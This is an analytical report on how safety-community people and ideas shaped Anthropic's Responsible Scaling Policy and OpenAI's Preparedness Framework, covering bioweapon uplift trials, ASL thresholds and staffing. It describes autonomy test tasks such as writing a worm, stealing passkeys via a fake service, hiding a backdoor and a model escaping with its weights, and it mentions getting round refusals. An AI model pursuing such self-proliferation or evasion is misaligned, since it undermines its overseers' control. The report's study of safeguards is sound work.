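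Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that Amodei received a Slack message in mid-February from senior safety staff, who worried that a model days from release could help create bioweapons without the right safeguards. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time.

In March Anthropic described what was probably the same trial. Small groups of its own employees and outside participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and those with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet. But even the best plan from a participant with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Experts who separately tested the model were divided. Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of the threshold for stronger safeguards but that its models were getting close.

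So the team could stop a release, at least briefly, even when a delay hurt the business. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test of Anthropic's seriousness was whether it would put business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. Anthropic passed that test by waiting ten days, but it was an easy pass because the answer came back favourable. The episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the answer had been unfavourable.

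### The trial behind ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require safeguards based on what a model can do. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, which it had never used before. Its chief scientist said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create a bioweapon or engineer a pandemic, according to a TIME article copied on Longterm Wiki.

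Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials the company ran in which participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded each plan against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Participants with a Claude 4 model, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures.

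This design answers the main complaint in *Propaganda or Science* because it has a comparison group and an unrestricted model. It only partly answers the complaint about secrecy, since Anthropic plotted the scores in a chart but did not say in the text how many people took part. The study was now funded by the company that sells the model. That company has a reason to play the danger down, but also a reason to play it up if danger impresses customers and governments.

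The trial also tested planning on paper. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot study in a real laboratory, where eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than sceptics assume, at least for easy tasks. But eight people are far too few to support firm conclusions. If four had used Claude and all succeeded, while only one of the other four did, a result that favourable to Claude would still occur by chance one time in fourteen. Anthropic therefore co-sponsored a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

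Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make such weapons. Goldman made a stronger claim, writing that the ASL-3 label means a model significantly improves someone's ability to do this. The safeguards included classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information, and stronger security to prevent theft of the model.

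Anthropic called an AI-assisted biological attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario. It said it put biology first because a virus can spread far beyond its first target and because synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment have become cheaper and easier to get. The first reason is the expected-value argument that effective altruists had used to rank pandemics highly, although anyone who has lived through a pandemic could arrive at it independently.

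### How the forecast looks now

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. He predicted a substantial risk that models without safeguards would be able to supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. No such attack has happened, but he did not predict one. The decision on Opus 4, 22 months after his testimony, suggests that his timing was about right for written plans. It is still uncertain whether a novice could carry out such a plan, and the forecast is hard to prove wrong because it applies only to models without safeguards.

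In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked misuse of Claude that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which someone wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes the people Anthropic blocked as scientists. Amodei's forecast was about AI widening the range of people who could attempt an attack, and scientists who apply for grants were already in that range. The case is therefore better evidence that there is misuse for the filters to block than that novices have become dangerous.

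*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months.

Trials that give a novice a chatbot may soon be out of date too. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send their questions to AI agents that run specialised biological software. Someone with such an agent could skip many of the steps where novices in the trials went wrong.

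The cyber threat has grown beyond what Amodei forecast in 2023, when he only suspected that the dangers he had found in biology might also exist in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic declared its Mythos model too powerful for public release after it found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

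Biology reached the top of Anthropic's list of threats mainly because the worst case was so bad. Hacking moved up the list as the models got better at it, which would have worried a software company whatever its founders believed about existential risk.

### Who joined the team

If the existential-risk community brought these priorities into Anthropic, some of its members should work there, and they should be more common in biology than in hacking, which already had a large profession. The evidence that they are more common in biology is stronger than the evidence that they work at Anthropic.

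Graham fits neither half well. The CV he filed with the US Congress starts with an economics degree and a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. He worked briefly on a machine-learning and biology project at X, Google's research lab, then spent two years as a special adviser to the British prime minister, where his work included overseeing the government's biosecurity strategy. He lists no EA organisation, but he does list a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI whose first author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2018 report on malicious use. He therefore knew people in that community before he joined Anthropic, though co-writing a paper is not evidence that he feared extinction.

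He told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled", meaning he believed AI models will keep getting better, and that people who choose to join the team are probably more AGI-pilled than most. Many people who want to get rich from AI also believe that models will keep getting better.

On the cyber side, Keane Lucas is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in engineering from Carnegie Mellon. He presented the team's results at DEF CON, the world's largest hacker convention. His background fits the idea that cyber staff came from the military and security research, though he is only one example. The team has worked with Pattern Labs, an outside company, to test Claude 4's hacking skills.

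The biology staff are harder to trace. Goldman mentions a bioengineering expert and three physicists on the team but doesn't name them. A 2025 Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, required an advanced degree in biology or substantial professional experience in biological research. It described one suitable candidate as a biologist "concerned about the implications of AI development". That would appeal to effective altruists, but also to many biologists who have never heard of the movement. The experts Anthropic consulted in 2023 had decades of experience, so most of them must have started in biosecurity before effective altruism existed.

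The existential-risk community's influence is easier to see in Anthropic's tests than in its staff. Anthropic measures Claude's skill at virology problems with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and Open Philanthropy, a funder from that community, helped pay for the test's human comparison scores. A biologist who joined the team with no interest in existential risk would still be using a measure the community helped fund. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them, which Anthropic cites as a reason to take biological risk seriously.

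The team has stayed small. Goldman put it at about 15 researchers in September 2025, and Graham's CV lists the same number plus dozens of outside contractors. Graham was still leading it in spring 2026. Anthropic gave the team a blog in 2025. Three of the first six posts were about hacking, one was about biology, one was about Claude running a shop, and one was about Claude helping staff operate a robot dog.

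In 2025 the team was part of the policy division under Jack Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Clark told Goldman that this was "a very intentional decision", because the team's evidence is meant to inform public debate as well as the company. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how talk of safety can also serve a company's strategy. The team wrote in March 2025 that its work helps Anthropic to move "faster, not slower", because a company that has already planned its tests and thresholds can release models with more confidence.

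Clark and Amodei, the two people above Graham who could protect or close his team, had been writing or speaking about severe risks from AI for years before he arrived. They needed to hire people who were good at finding out what the models could do, whether or not those people shared their reasons for testing.

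## How did people and drafts from safety nonprofits shape company rules?

A test for dangerous abilities does little good unless somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic could test for itself how much Claude knew about viruses, but it drew on the work of ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), for a rule on how to act on the results. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, founded ARC after leaving the company. ARC Evals later became an independent nonprofit and changed its name to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

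Under what is now called an if-then commitment, a company whose model can do X must have safeguards Y in place or stop until it does. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) pitched this idea both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The company would halt if dangerous abilities turned up, and would otherwise lose little more than the cost of testing.

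### Where the rules came from

In February 2023, researchers met for a one-day workshop on testing models for dangerous abilities. Two of its three organisers, Steven Adler and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published that May, thanked the workshop's participants and set out much of what companies later adopted. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). It argued that a sufficiently worrying test result should delay a training run or pause one under way, and it asked companies to write internal policies for responding to such results. It did not say how bad a result had to be, or which safeguards would make it acceptable to continue.

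Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. Christiano was at ARC. Clark, Allan Dafoe and Shahar Avin had also co-written the 2018 report on malicious use. By 2023, people from the same circles were working at both companies and nonprofits and writing papers together, so the companies had not simply received the idea from charities without having considered it themselves.

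Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. On its first page, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating that framework. ARC Evals did not publish its own account until a week later, so Anthropic must have worked from drafts and conversations.

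ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the content and design of its own account, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing and language. Anthropic did not name the employees who wrote its version.

In 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky worked with METR to define policies like Anthropic's and make a public case for them, and he privately encouraged companies to adopt them. The Carnegie Endowment published his primer on the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, in 2024, a year after Anthropic's policy came out, so it can't have been a source for that policy. He credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper.

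Anthropic's policy has several ancestors besides ARC Evals.

| Part of the first policy | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The if-then structure | Christiano and ARC Evals |
| Tests for autonomous replication | Anthropic, in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals |
| Tests for biological weapons | Anthropic's own red teaming, with biosecurity experts it did not name |
| Security for model weights | A forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and others |
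| The ladder of safety levels | The US government's biosafety levels for laboratories |
| Safeguards for existing models | Largely the promises to the White House in July 2023 |

ARC Evals therefore supplied the structure of the policy but not its concern with biology, which Anthropic was already testing for. ARC Evals specialised in autonomous replication, which is much closer to the traditional fear of a machine that escapes human control. This focus also brought hacking into the policy indirectly. Anthropic published five sample tasks for testing whether a model could survive on its own, and three require hacking: setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' passkeys, writing a worm that spreads to poorly protected computers, and exploiting a flaw in a database. The other two are hiding a backdoor in an open model and adding a feature to some web software.

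The most concrete hacking tests in Anthropic's first policy came from the worry that a model might spread by itself. Anthropic promised only to work with experts in the near future to develop tests of whether people could use Claude to carry out cyberattacks.

### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's first biological threshold would classify a model as ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The wording covers every kind of misuse, but Anthropic chose biological weapons as the first area to test.

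A model would meet the threshold even if it needed more training to become dangerous, as long as that training cost less than 1% of the original training. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests would not keep it below the threshold, because someone who stole it could cheaply train the refusals away.

Testing had to begin well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic committed to test every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the alarm would go off at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396. The alarm would then go off, and effective compute could still grow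 by about half before reaching 600, which would leave time to finish the tests. This plan assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and that testers can draw out the model's full abilities, and neither is certain.

The tests could start with a quick quiz and go on to something more thorough only if the model did well. In September 2023, Anthropic was still developing the biological tests and gave no threshold for them, so the result would depend almost entirely on what it considered a substantial increase in risk. For autonomy, it did give a threshold, which a model would cross if it succeeded at least once in ten tries on at least half the tasks.

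In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky called Anthropic's wording similar in spirit to his own example but less specific. His example was a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the line when its advice gives that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment either, but the definition at least gives people the same number to debate.

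If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic could train it further only with security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal it, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, world-class experts had to spend at least dozens of hours per subject attacking its safeguards and fail to get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic also had to screen conversations automatically, keep records for 30 days and quickly fix any jailbreak that could enable a catastrophe. Vetted cancer researchers might still get access to biological abilities that the public could not use.

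If a model triggered the warning test before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it decided the test was too sensitive, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock the weights away, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them. If it discovered this only after release, it would stop taking new customers and look for an emergency among the existing ones.

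All of this was voluntary. Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The first five trustees included Christiano, who had designed the framework, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. A RAND researcher had helped with the security rules. As trustees, Christiano and Matheny could therefore comment on proposed changes to the policy.

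Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, argued in 2024 that the policy worked by changing incentives inside the company. A missing safeguard could now delay a release, which put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams. People on those teams asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, since their deadline depended on when a model reached a certain level of ability. He said 8% of staff worked on security. This is an insider's account, but it fits what happened in May 2025, when Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 and released the model without a long pause.

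### How strict was the first version?

ARC Evals' advice differed from Anthropic's text on how to handle competition from less careful companies. ARC Evals worried that cautious companies would stop while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could keep going if its competitors' progress was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

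Anthropic's first version had a much narrower exception. The company could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. This was stricter than the nonprofit had recommended. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic broadened the exception in its second version to cover any competitor that was about to cross one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

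Some people in the safety community thought conditional promises were the wrong thing to ask for and wanted governments to slow AI down directly. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, answered them in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and called good scaling policies a necessary first step. ARC Evals was more careful. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and after readers complained, it edited its account to stress that such promises were no substitute for regulation.

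### Who moved between the nonprofits and the companies?

Ideas can travel in a draft, but some of the people behind these ones later took jobs where they could apply them.

| Person | Nonprofit background | Position at Anthropic | What the position gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment | Member of technical staff from January 2025 | Work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, including leading its third version |
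| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher at Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025 | Staff member from November 2025 | A part in designing Claude's character and the written account of how it should behave |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Trustee from September 2023 | A say in appointing directors, and consultation on changes to the policy |

Karnofsky went from the funder to the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic. In April 2024, he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he would study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot them early and what protection they would require. Someone writing a scaling policy has to work on nearly the same questions. Nine months later Anthropic hired him without announcing it, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s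 husband* (2025). He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and the company confirmed that he was working on its scaling policy.

He easily meets the first three criteria for a carrier. He was concerned about catastrophe long before he took the job, the job gave him power over the rules, and the documents connect him to the rules both before and after he arrived. The version he led, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, so his influence did not necessarily make the rules stricter. His views may also have reached Anthropic's leaders through his family ties to them, whether or not he had a job there.

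Carlsmith is a philosopher who led an Open Philanthropy team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. His job at Anthropic has little to do with the biological and cyber tests, though any account of how Claude should behave affects how it responds to dangerous requests.

The best-documented moves from these nonprofits led to general policy and Claude's character, not to biosecurity jobs.

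People also moved from companies to nonprofits. Christiano and Beth Barnes had both worked at OpenAI before they helped build ARC Evals, which Barnes led and which tested companies' models from outside. By the spring of 2023 their team had tested both GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before wider release. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, got the structure for its rules from other former OpenAI employees. They developed the idea at nonprofits, using much of what they had learned at OpenAI.

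### How newcomers get in

A student worried about AI who has no contacts in the field can start with the job board at 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation. It also publishes long interviews with people in the field about where to work. *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* covers, among other topics, whether it is good to join an AI lab that you think is particularly careful. After joining one, Karnofsky returned for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* to discuss how a frontier company can reduce risk. Listeners were getting career advice from someone with a stake in the answer, although the interviewer also discussed the case against his views.

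Joseph has advised anyone thinking of helping a company build more powerful models to ask the staff how that work leads to a better outcome, get a second opinion from safety researchers elsewhere, and look at the company's record and governance.

Research training programmes give newcomers work they can show to employers. In MATS, one of the best known, participants spend several weeks on a project under an experienced researcher, who may work at an AI company. Fellowships at places like the Centre for the Governance of AI offer similar experience in policy. Mentors can see people work before recommending them, which is more useful to an employer than an enthusiastic letter. Placement rates for these programmes are little evidence of influence on company rules, because "a job in AI safety" can be at a university, a charity or a company, and most jobs at a company give no control over its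 policy.

In 2026, commenters on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argued about how many of METR's staff came from the safety community. One critic guessed that around 60% of the community's talent and funding had gone into plans that combined tests with company commitments. Someone who hires for METR replied that only two or three of its current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before joining. The critic then listed 14 staff, about half the names on METR's page, who had been around the community for four to eight years.

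The METR recruiter went through the list and pointed out that one person had come straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate. Both sides can be right, because METR seems to have hired few people from other safety jobs but many from the circle of people who wanted such jobs. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that people in the community absorb the ideas first and find a position later. The 60% figure is only one critic's impression, and another commenter thought it was overstated.

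### Should people who fear AI help to build it?

When Carlsmith changed jobs, he published his reasons for the move and most of the reasons against it. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also believes that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

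Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, because he thinks other companies will go ahead whatever it does. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a company at the frontier can do useful work that outsiders can't easily do. He adds that it can show the public alarming behaviour by AI models and support regulation with some authority. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but admits that the comparison has to include what its employees would be doing instead. He also argues that one person's work there could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good.

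Some people think the priority is to restrain AI development, and that nobody can do this well from inside a company that restraint would hurt. Carlsmith supports restraint, but replies that a pause only buys time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. Others complain that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community, which encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic adds to this problem, but he joined anyway.

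He also worried about his freedom to speak. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs approval to write about his work there but can write what he likes about AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledges that an employee can feel pressure even without a formal rule.

Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so someone who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release may lose a fortune by saying so. One reader asked why anyone in that position would accept shares. An Anthropic employee answered that the shares had almost no effect on their own decisions, and that the money could do a lot of good. Anthropic had matched early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Another reader replied, surely rightly, that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith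 decided to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider if his role changed.

The objection is strong, but it applies less to a philosopher working on Claude's character than to whoever decides whether Claude has crossed a biological threshold. Refusing the shares would not remove every bias, because a salary, friends and a respected job can also make it unpleasant to conclude that your employer should stop.

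Carlsmith himself identifies the biggest weakness in the case for joining Anthropic. He is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when it would badly hurt the business. Most of the good actions on his list do the business little harm, or even help its reputation. But an if-then commitment matters most when keeping it would hurt the business.

He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and readers asked how anyone would recognise it. Karnofsky had faced a similar question in 2025. Speaking for himself, and without trying to match the company's policy, he said that no particular level of ability would make him stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to, he would want no part of it. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether governments and other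 companies would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. He said he could not "draw a line in the sand" at a test result, though in 2023 he had been helping METR persuade companies to draw such lines in advance.

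## Who built and ran OpenAI's preparedness team?

OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities before it had a preparedness team. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to attack the model, including specialists in biological risk and cybersecurity and researchers on long-term AI alignment. ARC Evals checked whether the model could copy itself and keep running. Testers could get GPT-4 to share information relevant to biological weapons, but OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) later pointed out that this didn't show whether the model offered anything the internet did not.

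Some of OpenAI's own staff had worried about such dangers for years. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious use, had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jade Leung, who helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous abilities with her colleague Steven Adler, had come from there too. Brundage meets the first test for a carrier because his concern came before the job. But he worked on policy, and OpenAI chose someone else to run the preparedness team, which it built to act on these concerns.

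### An academic in charge

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 as part of its contribution to the British government's AI Safety Summit. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor known for research on making image classifiers harder to fool, led the team. OpenAI gave it four subjects: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, and models that copy themselves and adapt. The team also had to write a policy on developing models safely, which became the Preparedness Framework.

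In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a short talk that December, Madry (2023) distinguished the team from two others at the company. Safety Systems dealt with people exploiting OpenAI's own products, and Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness took on "bad people doing bad things with AI", and had to forecast how that danger would change as models improved. Madry said he was concerned with "merely catastrophic" risks as well as existential ones. He also wanted evidence good enough to show when a risk was not real yet. A few days earlier, in his Senate *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he had said he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and data-driven predictions.

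On this evidence, Madry does not fit the definition of a carrier well. He may have feared worse than he said in public, but both statements date from after he took the job, and an engineer with no particular views on extinction could have made either. The job gave him power over the tests, and his team was finishing the framework, although he said the whole company had helped shape it. But OpenAI named the four subjects in the same announcement that introduced him as head of the team, so he probably did not choose them.

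The documents point to other influences. OpenAI described the framework as one way to keep the promises it made to the White House in July 2023, and praised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. Governments were asking for policies of this kind, and Anthropic had published its own three months before the framework.

### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The framework scored each model as low, medium, high or critical on four risks. A low score meant the model added little to what people could already do. For example, a chatbot no more useful to a weapons maker than a textbook would score low on CBRN.

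| Tracked risk | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster, for example twice as fast, at key tasks | Breaks into well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and runs new attacks given only a goal |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself |
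| Persuasion | Matches ordinary human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person who can change opinion across a country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of tasks and acquires resources | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research alone |

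OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to revise them. It explained the critical level for autonomy by warning that a model able to do AI research alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which AI keeps improving AI. That idea comes directly from the literature on existential risk, and the framework included it even though the head of the team preferred measurements to scenarios.

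Each model got two scores on every risk, one before safeguards and one after. For the first score, testers used versions without safeguards that they had trained for the particular misuse. They had to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic's policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

If a model scored high on CBRN before safeguards, OpenAI would have to tighten its security to prevent theft of the model. If refusals and filters then lowered the score to medium, OpenAI could release the model. If the score stayed high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. If a model was still critical with its safeguards on, OpenAI would stop developing it, except to make it safer. These rules applied even if only one of the model's four scores was high or critical.

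The second score was the weak point. Testers got it by running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses will do badly on a test about viruses, but its low score is little evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI called the method flawed when dropping it in 2025.

Madry's team had no power to stop a release. It sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and a new Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leaders appointed. The group's chair recommended what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The leaders could also decide without consulting the group, and only the board could overrule them.

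An audience member at Madry's talk objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would have a clear selection bias. Madry answered that he disliked groupthink too, and that OpenAI also took outside advice. I think the greater weakness was that the person responsible for the business had the final say.

### One hundred people and GPT-4

The team published its first biological study on 31 January 2024. The team had recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the control group could use only the internet.

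Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy that also worked with RAND, wrote a task for each of five stages of making a biological weapon: choosing an agent, acquiring it, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. Participants had up to five hours. Experts then marked their answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

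| | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It did not make people faster or more inventive, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last result depends on the standard the researchers used for significance. They compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which made 50 comparisons. By the usual standard, two or three of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers set a stricter one, which no difference met. If they had looked only at total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. A strict standard helps prevent false alarms, but OpenAI wanted an early warning, and it acknowledged that missing a real danger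 could be far worse than a false alarm.

The student result has a more serious problem. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, so their figure of 0.25 may well be too low. This matters because students are much closer than professional biologists to the people with basic training in the framework's definition of high risk.

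OpenAI also found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected. It thought a lack of laboratory access and skill was more likely to stop attackers than a lack of information. This supports Shazeda Ahmed's objection that the recipes were already available. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's conclusion, like RAND's, might claim more than the results supported. Los Alamos National Laboratory later joined OpenAI to study how models that handle more than text might help people without expertise create a biological threat.

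Adler was one of the study's 13 authors, and they thanked Brundage and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment. So people who had long worried about severe AI risk were close to the work, but much of the biological expertise came from Gryphon, which already worked on biosecurity.

### What changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself to that list, and removed persuasion from the framework.

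OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Its threshold for severe harm is almost the same as the one Anthropic set for a catastrophe in 2023, except that OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI said that Meta's safety framework had informed the five criteria, and that its own new reports on abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. By 2025, then, a company could write a respectable safety policy by reading its competitors' policies, whatever its own staff believed.

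OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and kept biology and hacking, even though outsiders had worried about persuasion most. When the team launched in 2023, it held a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds, and OpenAI reported that about 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. Some entrants may have avoided biology on purpose, because the contest asked for less obvious dangers. An effective altruist would probably have made the same choice as OpenAI, but so would anyone else who defined severe harm by mass casualties.

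OpenAI also changed its rule on releases. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new version has no low or medium level, and OpenAI can release a model with high capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rule also took safeguards into account before a release, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But outsiders no longer have a medium score they can ask to see, and only OpenAI can decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

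The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complained that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards worked. But the post called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Adler, who had left OpenAI by then, was broadly happy to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its promises. The first version had committed OpenAI to testing models that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible in a given field, whereas the second suggests such training only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

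OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the competitor. Anthropic already had a broadly similar exception.

The biological threshold became more precise. A model now has high capability if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. Without a fixed date, each new chatbot would become part of the baseline and make the next one look harmless.

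### A job that kept changing hands

Madry ran the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. Safety was a related part of that work, according to Fortune (2025). A former senior employee told a journalist for Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, April 2025).

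| Person | Background | Role | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT professor | Head of Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2024 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Former head of responsible AI at Facebook | Head of Preparedness | July 2024 to about March 2025 |
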